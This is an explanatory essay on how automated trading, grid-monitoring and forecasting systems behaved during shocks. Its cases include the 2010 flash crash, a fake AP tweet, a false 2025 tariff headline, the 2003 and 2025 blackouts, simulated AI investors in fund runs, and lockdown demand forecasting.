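Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. They usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly for the present, which works badly when the past is a poor guide. Some experts reply that events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and that forecasts about AI tend to be wrong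 together because they all depend on the same trend. Forecasts about countries in the same war can also be wrong together, so even dozens of questions about one conflict may provide little independent evidence.

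## Automated trading during political shocks

Unlike a forecast about a war, which has no effect until someone acts on it, a trading program acts on its own output, often within a fraction of a second, and its trades move the prices that other programs respond to. During a political shock this can go wrong even if every program works as designed, because many of them take in only prices and volumes, which do not show why a market is moving. Programs that process news can trade on a false report. Trading software can also contain ordinary faults, but these are not failures of context awareness, because they would do the same damage on a quiet day and no knowledge of the world would correct them.

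### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were falling on 6 May 2010 as the Greek debt crisis made investors fear that a European government would default. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5%. Within 15 minutes it had lost about 1,000 points, and it soon regained most of them.

The standard account is a joint report by two American regulators, the SEC, which oversees share trading, and the CFTC, which oversees futures. It focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or roughly $55,000 that day. Standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by early afternoon, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A large sale would therefore push the price down further than usual.

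At 2:32 a mutual fund group, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The group wanted to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The program was set to sell contracts each minute equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale took. The group had previously spread a sale at least this large over five hours, with people handling part of it.

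The 9% rule relies on high volume being a sign that plenty of buyers are present, which is reasonable on most days. But high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, rarely keep what they buy. When they resell a contract to one another, each sale adds to the volume without adding a lasting buyer. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume for a minute reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, though real demand is no higher.

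At 2:41, the fast traders had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts and started to sell. In three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume, but reduced their holdings by only about 2,000. The fund group's program sped up, and the price fell about 3%. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the fast traders traded another 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%, and orders to buy shrank to $58 million, about 1% of the morning's level.

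At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then rose. The fund group's program kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the halt, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, while prices recovered. Its selling alone can't explain the crash, because the market had run out of buyers at 2:45 but could absorb even faster selling a few minutes later.

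The trouble in ordinary shares lasted longer. Many firms had set their software to shut down after unusual price movements, so their staff had to work out what was happening. They considered whether the prices were data errors. Some also feared a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about, because so many kinds of security were falling at once. Even people with years of experience could not tell a fault from a crisis in a few minutes. Some firms stopped buying. Others switched to trading by hand but could handle only a few securities.

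With so few buyers left, some orders traded against placeholder quotes that dealers had posted at unrealistic prices to meet their duty to quote. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Each firm had a good reason to stop trading when its software flagged something unusual, but so many stopped at once that the loss of buyers distorted prices further.

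### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected that the fund group's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence that the program did little harm, because the program's rule kept its share near 9% regardless of its effect on the market. CME Group also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

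In 2015 the American government named another cause of the 2010 flash crash when it accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. Sarao's program kept several very large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price moved, so hardly any led to a trade. On the day of the crash they made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, and admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to one year of home detention after prosecutors asked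 for leniency.

Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but not that his spoofing caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond and found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as Sarao's and later price movements. They consider the regulators' original explanation sufficient, though they can't rule out that some other program was looking for the kind of imbalance Sarao created. Nobody outside the firms knows how most of the programs active that day worked.

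The clearest evidence on the high-frequency traders comes from a separate paper of the same title, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. It uses E-mini transaction records from every account for that day and the three days before. The second-by-second relationship between these traders' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. The high-frequency firms and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb one seller's 75,000. The fast programs evidently worked as usual, but in that day's conditions their usual trading made matters worse.

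Greek politics explains why the market was nervous, but no news explains the crash itself. A minimum price would have slowed the fund group's program without any information about Greece. Price data was available, but the program's owner had left it out of the inputs. The people who paused their trading, by contrast, suspected a political or economic disaster when none had happened.

### A tweet about explosions at the White House

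On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted at 1:08 p.m. in New York that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1%, in two minutes, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall cut the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion. The Associated Press and the White House soon denied the story, prices recovered about as fast as they had fallen, and most indexes ended the day higher.

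Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters already sold their articles in a digitised form that trading programs could read, as Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) explains. Zarroli's *Fake tweet causes financial markets drop* quotes Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading, who thought high-speed programs almost certainly accounted for how quickly markets fell after the fake tweet.

The speed of the fall is weak evidence that automated trading caused it. The fall took two minutes, and a person can read a 71-character tweet and act on it in a few seconds. At least one supplier of machine-readable news left Twitter out of its feed because tweets contained too much noise and too little context. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* considered it unclear whether news-scanning software had caused the fall, and blamed human traders as well. A few people or programs may also have sold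 because of the tweet, and others because prices were falling. Better fact-checking would not have helped a program that follows prices, because it never received the false report.

A trader who thought the tweet was probably a hoax could sensibly have sold anyway. Suppose a trader expects the market to drop 5% if the report is true, and expects selling and buying back to cost 0.5% if it is false. Selling at once is worthwhile if the chance that the report is true exceeds 0.5 / 5.5, or about 9%. If investors in general expected the same 5% drop, a 1% fall in the whole market could mean that they gave the report a one-in-five chance of being true. That would have been a fair guess about an unconfirmed post from a reliable agency, eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing.

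Traders could easily have checked the story, since the many reporters at the White House would soon have confirmed real explosions. But a trader who waited for confirmation would have sold after everyone else if the story was true. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, describes a longer-term version of this problem in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the transcript of a panel discussion. Algorithms make it cheap to trade quickly on imprecise information, which leaves less profit for anyone who trades slowly on precise information. Fewer people may then bother to check.

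### The tariff pause of 7 April 2025

On Monday 7 April 2025, a false headline sent share prices up. Shares had been falling for a third trading day because of the tariffs Donald Trump had announced the week before. In a television interview that morning, an interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, about a 90-day pause, and he replied only that Trump would decide. Shortly after 10:10 a.m. in New York, posts on X claimed Hassett had said Trump was considering such a pause for every country except China. The business channel CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters then reported it based on CNBC's headline.

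The S&P 500 had been down more than 4% earlier that morning, but within minutes of the posts it was up more than 3%. The gains disappeared after the White House called the story fake news, and the index closed 0.2% lower. CNBC and Reuters corrected their reports.

In 2013 the false story came from one hacked account, but this time it came from several accounts and two established newsrooms. A trader or program that waited for a second source would have found one, but the sources were not independent because each had copied the claim from another. People made the original mistake and passed it on, so a program that bought after reading the Reuters headline was acting on bad input from a normally reliable supplier. The prices do not show how much of the buying came from such programs and how much came from people watching CNBC.

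A plausibility check would also have missed the false report, because investors had been hoping for a pause and Hassett was a likely person to mention one. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs, excluding China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. The false and true reports were almost identical in content, so a system could have told them apart only by tracing each claim to its origin. The false report originated in an interview that anyone could replay.

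### Knight Capital's faulty server

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No political event was involved. A technician had failed to install new trading code on one of the firm's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still present on that server. When customers' orders arrived, the old function kept sending orders to the market because it did not record that the customers' orders had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

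Knight Capital could have reduced its losses with a limit on the number of shares it could buy or a quick way to shut the system down, but not with knowledge of the day's news. Its staff first misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the losses grow faster. Lists of algorithmic disasters often include the case beside the flash crash, but it is evidence about testing and installing software, not about whether machines can understand events.

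### How AI investors behaved in a simulated run

Most of the programs in these episodes were older automation or have not been described well enough to tell. Newer trading systems learn, and how they learn seems to matter a great deal. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a research bulletin from the European Central Bank (ECB), compared two kinds of AI in a simulated mutual fund. Several AI agents acted as investors, each choosing whether to redeem its shares (sell them back to the fund). Redeeming brought a small but certain return. An investor who stayed could earn more but would get nothing if the fund failed.

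The fund failed whatever the investors did if its finances were very weak, and if they were strong enough, it survived even when everyone redeemed. In between, the outcome depended on what the investors did, as in a bank run. Staying was better if the others stayed, and redeeming was better if they left.

One group of agents used Q-learning, a simple method in which an algorithm estimates the value of each action and updates that estimate after every result. All these agents redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive anything. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

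For example, suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 four times out of five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1.6. The algorithm moves its estimate 30% of the way towards each new result. If its estimate for staying starts at the correct 1.6 and the fund fails twice in a row, the estimate falls to 1.12 and then to 0.78. This is less than redeeming pays, so the algorithm redeems, without any information about why the fund failed. It then gets no more results from staying, so unless it experiments, nothing corrects the mistake.

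The other agents were language models, which received a description of the situation and reasoned about it. They never redeemed when the fund was strong. In the middle range, some redeemed and others did not, although they were identical models with identical instructions. Anand and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found different predictions of what the other investors would do. Economic theory allows either outcome in that range, and the prompt gave no reason to prefer one.

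When the language models also each received slightly inaccurate private information about the fund, their beliefs became more alike and they made the same choice. The Q-learning agents did not respond to this information. The information made the language models more predictable by making them act together, which is good if they all stay in the fund but dangerous if they all leave.

These experiments concern one stylised decision, whereas a real fund has human customers, managers and regulators. They do show that "AI trading" is too broad a category for predicting what happens in a panic. Agents with the same goal in the same environment behaved in opposite ways because they had learned differently.

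### The case for and against herding

The most common worry about AI in markets is herding, which the Bank of England assessed in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* summarises the argument that firms with similar models and data are likely to take similar positions and sell together when markets are in turmoil. But AI could also improve risk management and give investors more individual strategies, which would make herding less likely.

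Danielsson and Uthemann worry mainly about speed. When a shock hits, an AI system has to choose between holding and selling. If it predicts that the shock will pass, it may buy while prices are low, which calms the market. If it predicts that others will sell, it gains by selling first. Systems that predict a sell-off at the same time could turn a crisis that once took days or weeks into one that takes minutes or hours. In the flash crash, by contrast, the fast traders were not trying to escape anything. Because AI systems can respond to a shock in either way, they could make markets calmer in most years and worse in a few, so a long quiet period would not be good evidence of safety.

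Experiments with language models give some support to the more hopeful view. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, ran language models through trading experiments designed for people. The models relied more on their own information and copied other traders less than the human participants did. They could still herd when they were told to maximise profit and following the others was the profitable choice.

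Paul Kedrosky, an investor and MIT research fellow, told the Atlanta Fed panel about a simulation of seven lightly disguised financial crises, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The language models tended to assume that a crisis would work itself out, and they exaggerated the importance of trivial events. Kedrosky thinks this is because they were trained on people's writing, and people predict worst at turning points. An investor who underestimates a crisis will not join a run, which helps the market if the fear is groundless but can hurt the investor's clients if it is justified.

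Kedrosky also described a model in which AI traders monitor the whole market and adapt to it. Once they made up about 6% of the market, or even slightly less, the market became synchronised and went through repeated crises. It would be a mistake to treat 6% as a real threshold, because Kedrosky called the work purely experimental, and traders that all monitor the same things and adapt to one another are already close to synchronised by assumption.

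It is also hard to say how much trading such systems do now. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60–70% of equity trading by volume in the United States and other large markets. In *Agents of change*, a speech given the following month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026). Both can be true, because an algorithm can use machine learning to estimate the next second's price without being an agent that devises its own strategy. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point. Breeden expected the situation to change quickly,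 and warned that AI agents might amplify a shock if they responded in the same way to the same trigger.

### Did machines misread the midterm elections?

The stock market fall of 5 November 2026 is a useful test of how readily to blame automated trading. After the Democrats' sweeping victory in the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, its largest one-day loss since April 2025. The Nasdaq 100, which contains the largest companies in that index, lost $2.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Analysts said that investors expected tougher scrutiny of AI, and more local opposition to data centres now that Democrats had won many governorships.

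The fall on 5 November certainly concerned artificial intelligence, but that does not mean AI caused it. At a central banking conference in June, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund addressed two separate questions in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026): whether the soaring value of AI companies was a danger to the financial system, and how AI was changing the business of finance. The first is plainly relevant to the fall. Connecting the fall with the second would require evidence of the following kind.

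| Evidence that automated systems misread the election | What is known about 5 November |
|---|---|
| Prices recover quickly although nothing new has happened | The Nasdaq closed 5.5% down, and AI shares had also fallen the day before |
| Shares with no connection to the news fall as much as the rest | Chip shares fell 12% on average, but Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2.2% |
| Account records show that programs started or dominated the selling | No such records have come to light |
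| Firms' logs show that software drew a wrong conclusion from the results | No such logs have come to light |

The pattern of losses suggests that sellers were distinguishing between companies. AMD, a chip maker, fell 17%, and Nebius, which rents out computing power, fell 15%. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the new data-centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028, and the companies that fell most were broadly those most exposed to such pauses. Programs that sell whatever is falling would explain the losses nearly as well, because they would also have hit these companies hardest. Many of the same shares had risen furthest in earlier months, and CoreWeave and Nebius had already lost a great deal since early October as investors worried about their financing.

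Even if the fall was a mistake, it would not be evidence against automated systems in particular, because human investors could also have exaggerated what state governors can do to data centres. There is so far no public evidence that automated systems misread the election, and such evidence is hard to get. After the 2010 crash, which lasted minutes, regulators needed almost five months and privileged access to trading data to produce their report, and economists were still arguing about the crash years later.

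### Why a circuit breaker needs no understanding

The exchange halted E-mini trading at 2:45:28, before anyone had diagnosed the flash crash. Its rule applied only to cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off another. The rule halted trading if such a cascade would carry the E-mini more than six index points, roughly half a percent, beyond its last price range. During the halt, as Kirilenko and colleagues explain, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The market then reopened with an auction at a single price.

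Selling programs react in milliseconds, but many potential buyers need longer to see that the price is low, check that the data are right and find the money. A trading halt lets their orders accumulate, so they are all available to sellers when trading resumes. The same rule works whether the fall was caused by a terrorist attack, a false tweet or a mistyped order, and it leaves people to find out which it was.

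It is not certain that the halt ended the flash crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that published prices for a large fund tracking the S&P 500 were increasingly delayed as the market fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the halt, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The halt may also have allowed the data to be corrected, in which case it was necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Aldrich and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

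A firm that switches off its own trading software removes one possible buyer but leaves the sellers in place, which is how ordinary shares came to trade at a penny on 6 May. An exchange that halts a market stops buyers and sellers together, but the existing market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered that day. After the crash, regulators introduced five-minute halts for individual shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes, beginning with the companies in the S&P 500.

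Some false stories also fail to trigger market-wide circuit breakers. The fall after the White House tweet was only about 1%, far too small for a market-wide halt. The false tariff headline pushed the S&P 500 up, and American market-wide breakers respond only to falls. Lower thresholds would halt trading after more false stories, but they would also interrupt it more often when the news is real.

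Those interruptions have drawbacks. A pension fund that urgently needs to sell can't, and nobody knows what its shares are worth during the halt. Selling may move to a related market that is still open. Investors who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it comes, so the breaker can speed up the fall it was supposed to stop. This happened in China in January 2016, when a new breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. It closed the market twice in its first week, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended it. If a fall reflects a real change in what companies are worth, as the one in November 2026 may have, a halt only postpones it.

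Central bankers are now asking whether AI trading needs stronger safeguards. Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers as one way to limit runs by learning algorithms. Breeden asked, as a subject for research and not a plan, whether markets need a kill switch that would restrict or halt all trading if "faulty AI models" set off a collapse. The Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to find out which features of AI agents produce herding. Breeden also thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an AI agent does.

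A switch meant for faulty models would be difficult to put into practice because a person or program would have to establish within minutes that models were at fault, whereas price alone triggers a circuit breaker. That would have been possible with Knight Capital, when one firm was flooding the market with orders it did not want, but not in the flash crash, when the fast traders' programs were behaving as they had all week. A switch that went off whenever prices fell far enough would not require a diagnosis, but it would then be a circuit breaker, and it would stop the buyers too.

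## Power-grid monitoring before and during blackouts

Power grids depend on rules much like the exchange's trading halt. A device called a relay disconnects, or trips, a line or generator when its current or voltage passes a set limit. But the relay removes only that line or generator. The rest of the grid keeps running, and the electricity shifts at once to other lines, which may overload too. Operators therefore need to know the condition of the whole network, including neighbouring parts that belong to other companies.

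### How a control room sees the grid

Devices at power stations and substations measure voltages and power flows and record whether each switch is open or closed. Central computers collect the readings, usually every few seconds. Nobody could watch them all, so software sounds an alarm when a switch changes position or a measurement crosses a limit, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explains.

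Meters don't cover every line, and some give wrong readings. A program called a state estimator makes up for this with a mathematical model of the network, which includes a list of the lines in service. It looks for the set of voltages that best fits the readings, typically by making this sum as small as possible:

sum of [(measured value − value predicted by the model) / expected meter error]²

Suppose two identical lines run side by side and together carry 100 megawatts. If one trips, the meters correctly read 100 and 0. If the list is out of date and still shows both lines in service, the model requires equal flows, and the best fit is 50 on each. That differs from each meter reading by 50 megawatts, so the program reports that it has no acceptable solution.

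Once the estimator has a good solution, a second program simulates the loss of each important line, transformer or generator in turn. The grid meets the N-1 standard if it would stay within its limits after any single loss. Testing every pair takes far more work, since a grid with 800 components has 319,600 possible pairs. In 2003, American rules gave operators 30 minutes to restore a secure state after losing it.

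### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in the network of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, and spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and no further alarms appeared. At 14:41 the main server failed, and the stalled program moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Some screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds.

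FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that its alarm system had failed. Automatic pages alerted its computer staff to the server failures, but the staff did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that every process appeared to be running, and considered the problem solved. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines tripped after touching trees that had grown too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, and the first was at 44% of its rating. In simulations of the grid just before 15:05, none of the more than 800 possible events tested would have broken a limit. After the first line tripped, the grid no longer met the N-1 standard, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know it.

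This software was conventional and did not learn from data. FirstEnergy had installed its control system in 1995 and last made major updates in 1998. Most of the system kept working, collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the tripped lines by checking their screens one by one, but they had no reason to do so while they believed an alarm would sound.

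### A state estimator with the wrong list of lines

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was supposed to oversee reliability across a region that included FirstEnergy. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced a poor fit because a line in Indiana was out of service but the program still listed it as in service. An analyst corrected the list and had a good solution by 13:00. But to investigate the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

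Someone noticed the problem at about 14:40, but by then a second line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped after touching a tree. The line was in another organisation's area, and no automatic link reported its status to MISO's program. An engineer identified it as the likely cause at 15:09, but a MISO operator wrongly replied that it was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model fit. A phone call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, confirmed that the line was out. MISO's tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the loss of another line set off the uncontrollable part of the blackout.

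The Stuart-Atlanta line had almost no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network. It mattered only because its absence from the data disabled the program that could have warned of the danger there. MISO received signals that switches in FirstEnergy's network had opened, but its operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed the first major trip.

### Why the phone calls did not help

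People outside FirstEnergy's control room knew something was wrong, and many of them called. American Electric Power (AEP), which owned the other end of one line, reported at 14:32 that the line had tripped and reconnected. It called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment. The FirstEnergy operator answered that he saw no problem because there had been no alarm. AEP then treated its own data as a "fluke".

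From 15:35 the calls came faster. Two power stations reported voltage spikes, and the operator at the Perry nuclear plant warned three times, finally saying that the plant was close to shutting down. Tree trimmers reported a line touching a tree but named the wrong line, and the control room could see power flowing on the one they named. At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating". At 15:56 FirstEnergy staff knew that two of their lines were out but still suspected that AEP had "lost some major stuff".

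Rejecting the first call was more reasonable than it now looks. Suppose 2% of such reports are mistaken and the alarm system is down 0.1% of the time. After one report with no matching alarm, a mistaken caller is about 20 times as likely as a broken alarm system. After two independent reports, the chance that the alarms are broken rises to about 71%, and after three it exceeds 99%. The operators seem to have judged each call separately against the silent alarms, but together the calls were evidence that the alarms had failed. The 0.1% figure is probably too low for FirstEnergy, whose alarm software had failed before.

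The calls were not all independent, though, since AEP's first two concerned the same trip. They also went to different people, and the control room had no wall map on which staff could combine the reports. By about 15:46, when the staff had begun to grasp the situation, the only remedy left was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late for that. The case shows that people may not notice what software misses, even when they have the contextual information, because these operators dismissed it when the software raised no alarm.

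### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power much faster. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes an unremarkable spring morning, with Spain exporting about 5 gigawatts. Just after noon, power swung back and forth across the grid twice, for a few minutes each time. Spanish and French operators cut exports, and Spanish operators reconnected 11 lines, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). This calmed the swings but raised the voltage.

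The side effect comes from reactive power, the part of the energy in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus of it raises the voltage. High-voltage lines produce reactive power but use some of it up when they carry heavy loads, so adding lines and reducing the flow on them both tend to create a surplus. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it. Spain's wind and solar plants mostly absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage.

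At 12:32 the output of large renewable plants began to fall, dropping by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the grid therefore lost about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption as the voltage was rising. This figure is for plants with a power factor of 0.98, where the ratio of reactive to useful power is tan(arccos 0.98), or about 0.203. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the times of most later events, and POWER Magazine gives the time of the last one.

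| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

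The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and tripped more plants, which removed more absorption. Only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, so more was available, but staff had to switch the reactors by hand. Staff had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings had briefly made the voltage too low.

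Recognising the danger at 12:32:57 would have helped the operators little, because they had less than half a minute to act. According to Albustami and Taha, only equipment that adjusts voltage automatically could have limited the voltage rise in that time. The operators had more time in the preceding half hour, but they were dealing with the swings, and the voltage was still within its permitted range.

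### What the protections had assumed

Automatic load shedding started as designed in both countries. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means demand exceeds supply. But load shedding was the wrong remedy for excess voltage. In simulations by Albustami and Taha, disconnecting demand could raise voltage and trip more generators, because lines carrying less power absorb less reactive power. Greater inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have prevented the blackout either, according to the expert panel's simulations.

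Kurmayer writes in *Iberian Blackout Was 'First Of Its Kind', EU Expert Panel Concludes* that blackouts typically began with a sharp drop in voltage. The article quotes ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, calling the Iberian blackout the first of its kind in the world. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* makes the narrower claim that no earlier blackout in continental Europe's shared grid had involved a cascade of generators disconnecting as voltage rose.

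Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish grid, concluded that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It had an interest in that conclusion because its own slow, manual switching of reactors was one of the weaknesses. But the N-1 test would also have been poorly suited to this failure because it usually checks voltages on the main transmission lines after the grid has settled, while many relays measure the voltage inside a plant or a local network. When the Granada transformer tripped, the main line was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the 420 that most of Europe uses as its upper limit.

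Albustami and Taha consider whether the blackout was a "black swan", which nobody could have predicted, or a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people neglected. They conclude that the exact sequence would have been hard to predict but that the conditions behind it were visible. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, but some generators were only required to stay connected up to that level. Some relays were set to trip earlier than the rules allowed. POWER Magazine reports that the expert panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe.

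Albustami and Taha built a screening program to show that operators could have checked for the danger. The program uses the physics of the grid rather than learning from past events. For each possible event, it estimates the voltage at every relay over the next second or so. In a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes and weaknesses similar to those of Spain's grid, it flagged the fall in renewable output as dangerous before it happened. It also flagged 45 of 73 other events, so an operator would have received a long list of warnings. On four smaller test grids, it flagged all 55 dangerous events and only 5 of the 130 safe ones.

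These results assume good data from inside the plants. When the program had only measurements from the main transmission grid, it could not reach a conclusion about 98% of plants. It also checks only the events that someone has put on its list, and its designers have tested it only in simulation.

### Lost data, outdated data and a new kind of event

The failures of 2003 and 2025 had different causes, though both can look like failures of machines to interpret what was happening.

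| Failure | What the control room did not know | Was the event new? |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's alarms, 2003 | Three of its own lines had tripped | No, trees often trip lines in summer |
| MISO's state estimator, 2003 | A line in a neighbouring area was out | No |
| Iberian voltage control and protection, 2025 | How close the plants' relays were to tripping | The cascade was new, though its ingredients were not |

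FirstEnergy needed a program to check that its alarms were still working, and MISO needed a data link. Neither improvement requires an ability to handle unprecedented events. Even the danger of simultaneous failures was partly known, because three months earlier AEP had shown FirstEnergy studies in which losing two components at once could collapse voltage across north-east Ohio. Only the Iberian case is evidence about a truly new event, and the main obstacles there were protections designed for a different threat and controls that were too slow.

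Novelty detection would have performed differently in each case. A detector monitoring FirstEnergy's alarm log would have received data that looked like an exceptionally calm afternoon. MISO already had something close to a novelty detector in its state estimator, which flagged that the readings did not fit the model. Staff correctly looked for a mistake in the list of lines. In Spain, every main-grid voltage was within its limits at 12:32, so a detector that checked readings one at a time would probably have flagged little.

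### Forecasting demand during lockdown

None of these systems learned from data, as far as the investigations describe them. Models that forecast electricity demand usually do, and the lockdowns of spring 2020 tested how well they handle sudden change. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude studied the type of model that their employer, the utility EDF, relies on most. They fitted it to French data from 2012 to August 2019, then measured its average percentage error before and after the lockdown began.

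| Forecast | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive model | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive model that knows the date of the break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Model adjusted using Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Standard model that treats every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

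The standard model kept predicting too much demand, even though its inputs included actual demand from the day before and the week before. It had learned, for example, that demand jumps from Sunday to Monday as businesses open. In lockdown every day resembled a Saturday, so the model predicted a jump that no longer happened. Experts had to correct such forecasts by hand.

The adaptive models changed the weights on these patterns after each new observation. The best one had an error of 1.62% in the second period, close to normal, so it took about a month to recover. The standard model's error was still more than twice its usual level during the seven weeks that followed. Errors in real use would have been somewhat larger in every row, because the study used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

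Part of this success came from human knowledge. The researchers gave the best adaptive model the date of the break and allowed its weights to change sharply on that day, which reduced the error in the first month from 3.66% to 2.73%. Obst and colleagues also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, to adjust the French model before any French lockdown data existed. On the first two days, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts with this adjustment and 3,005 without it. The adjustment later became a disadvantage because Italian demand recovered sooner.

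The Saturday model performed poorly by itself but improved the combined forecast in the first month, because it predicted too little demand while the other models predicted too much. Someone had to recognize that a lockdown weekday would resemble a Saturday and add that model to the set.

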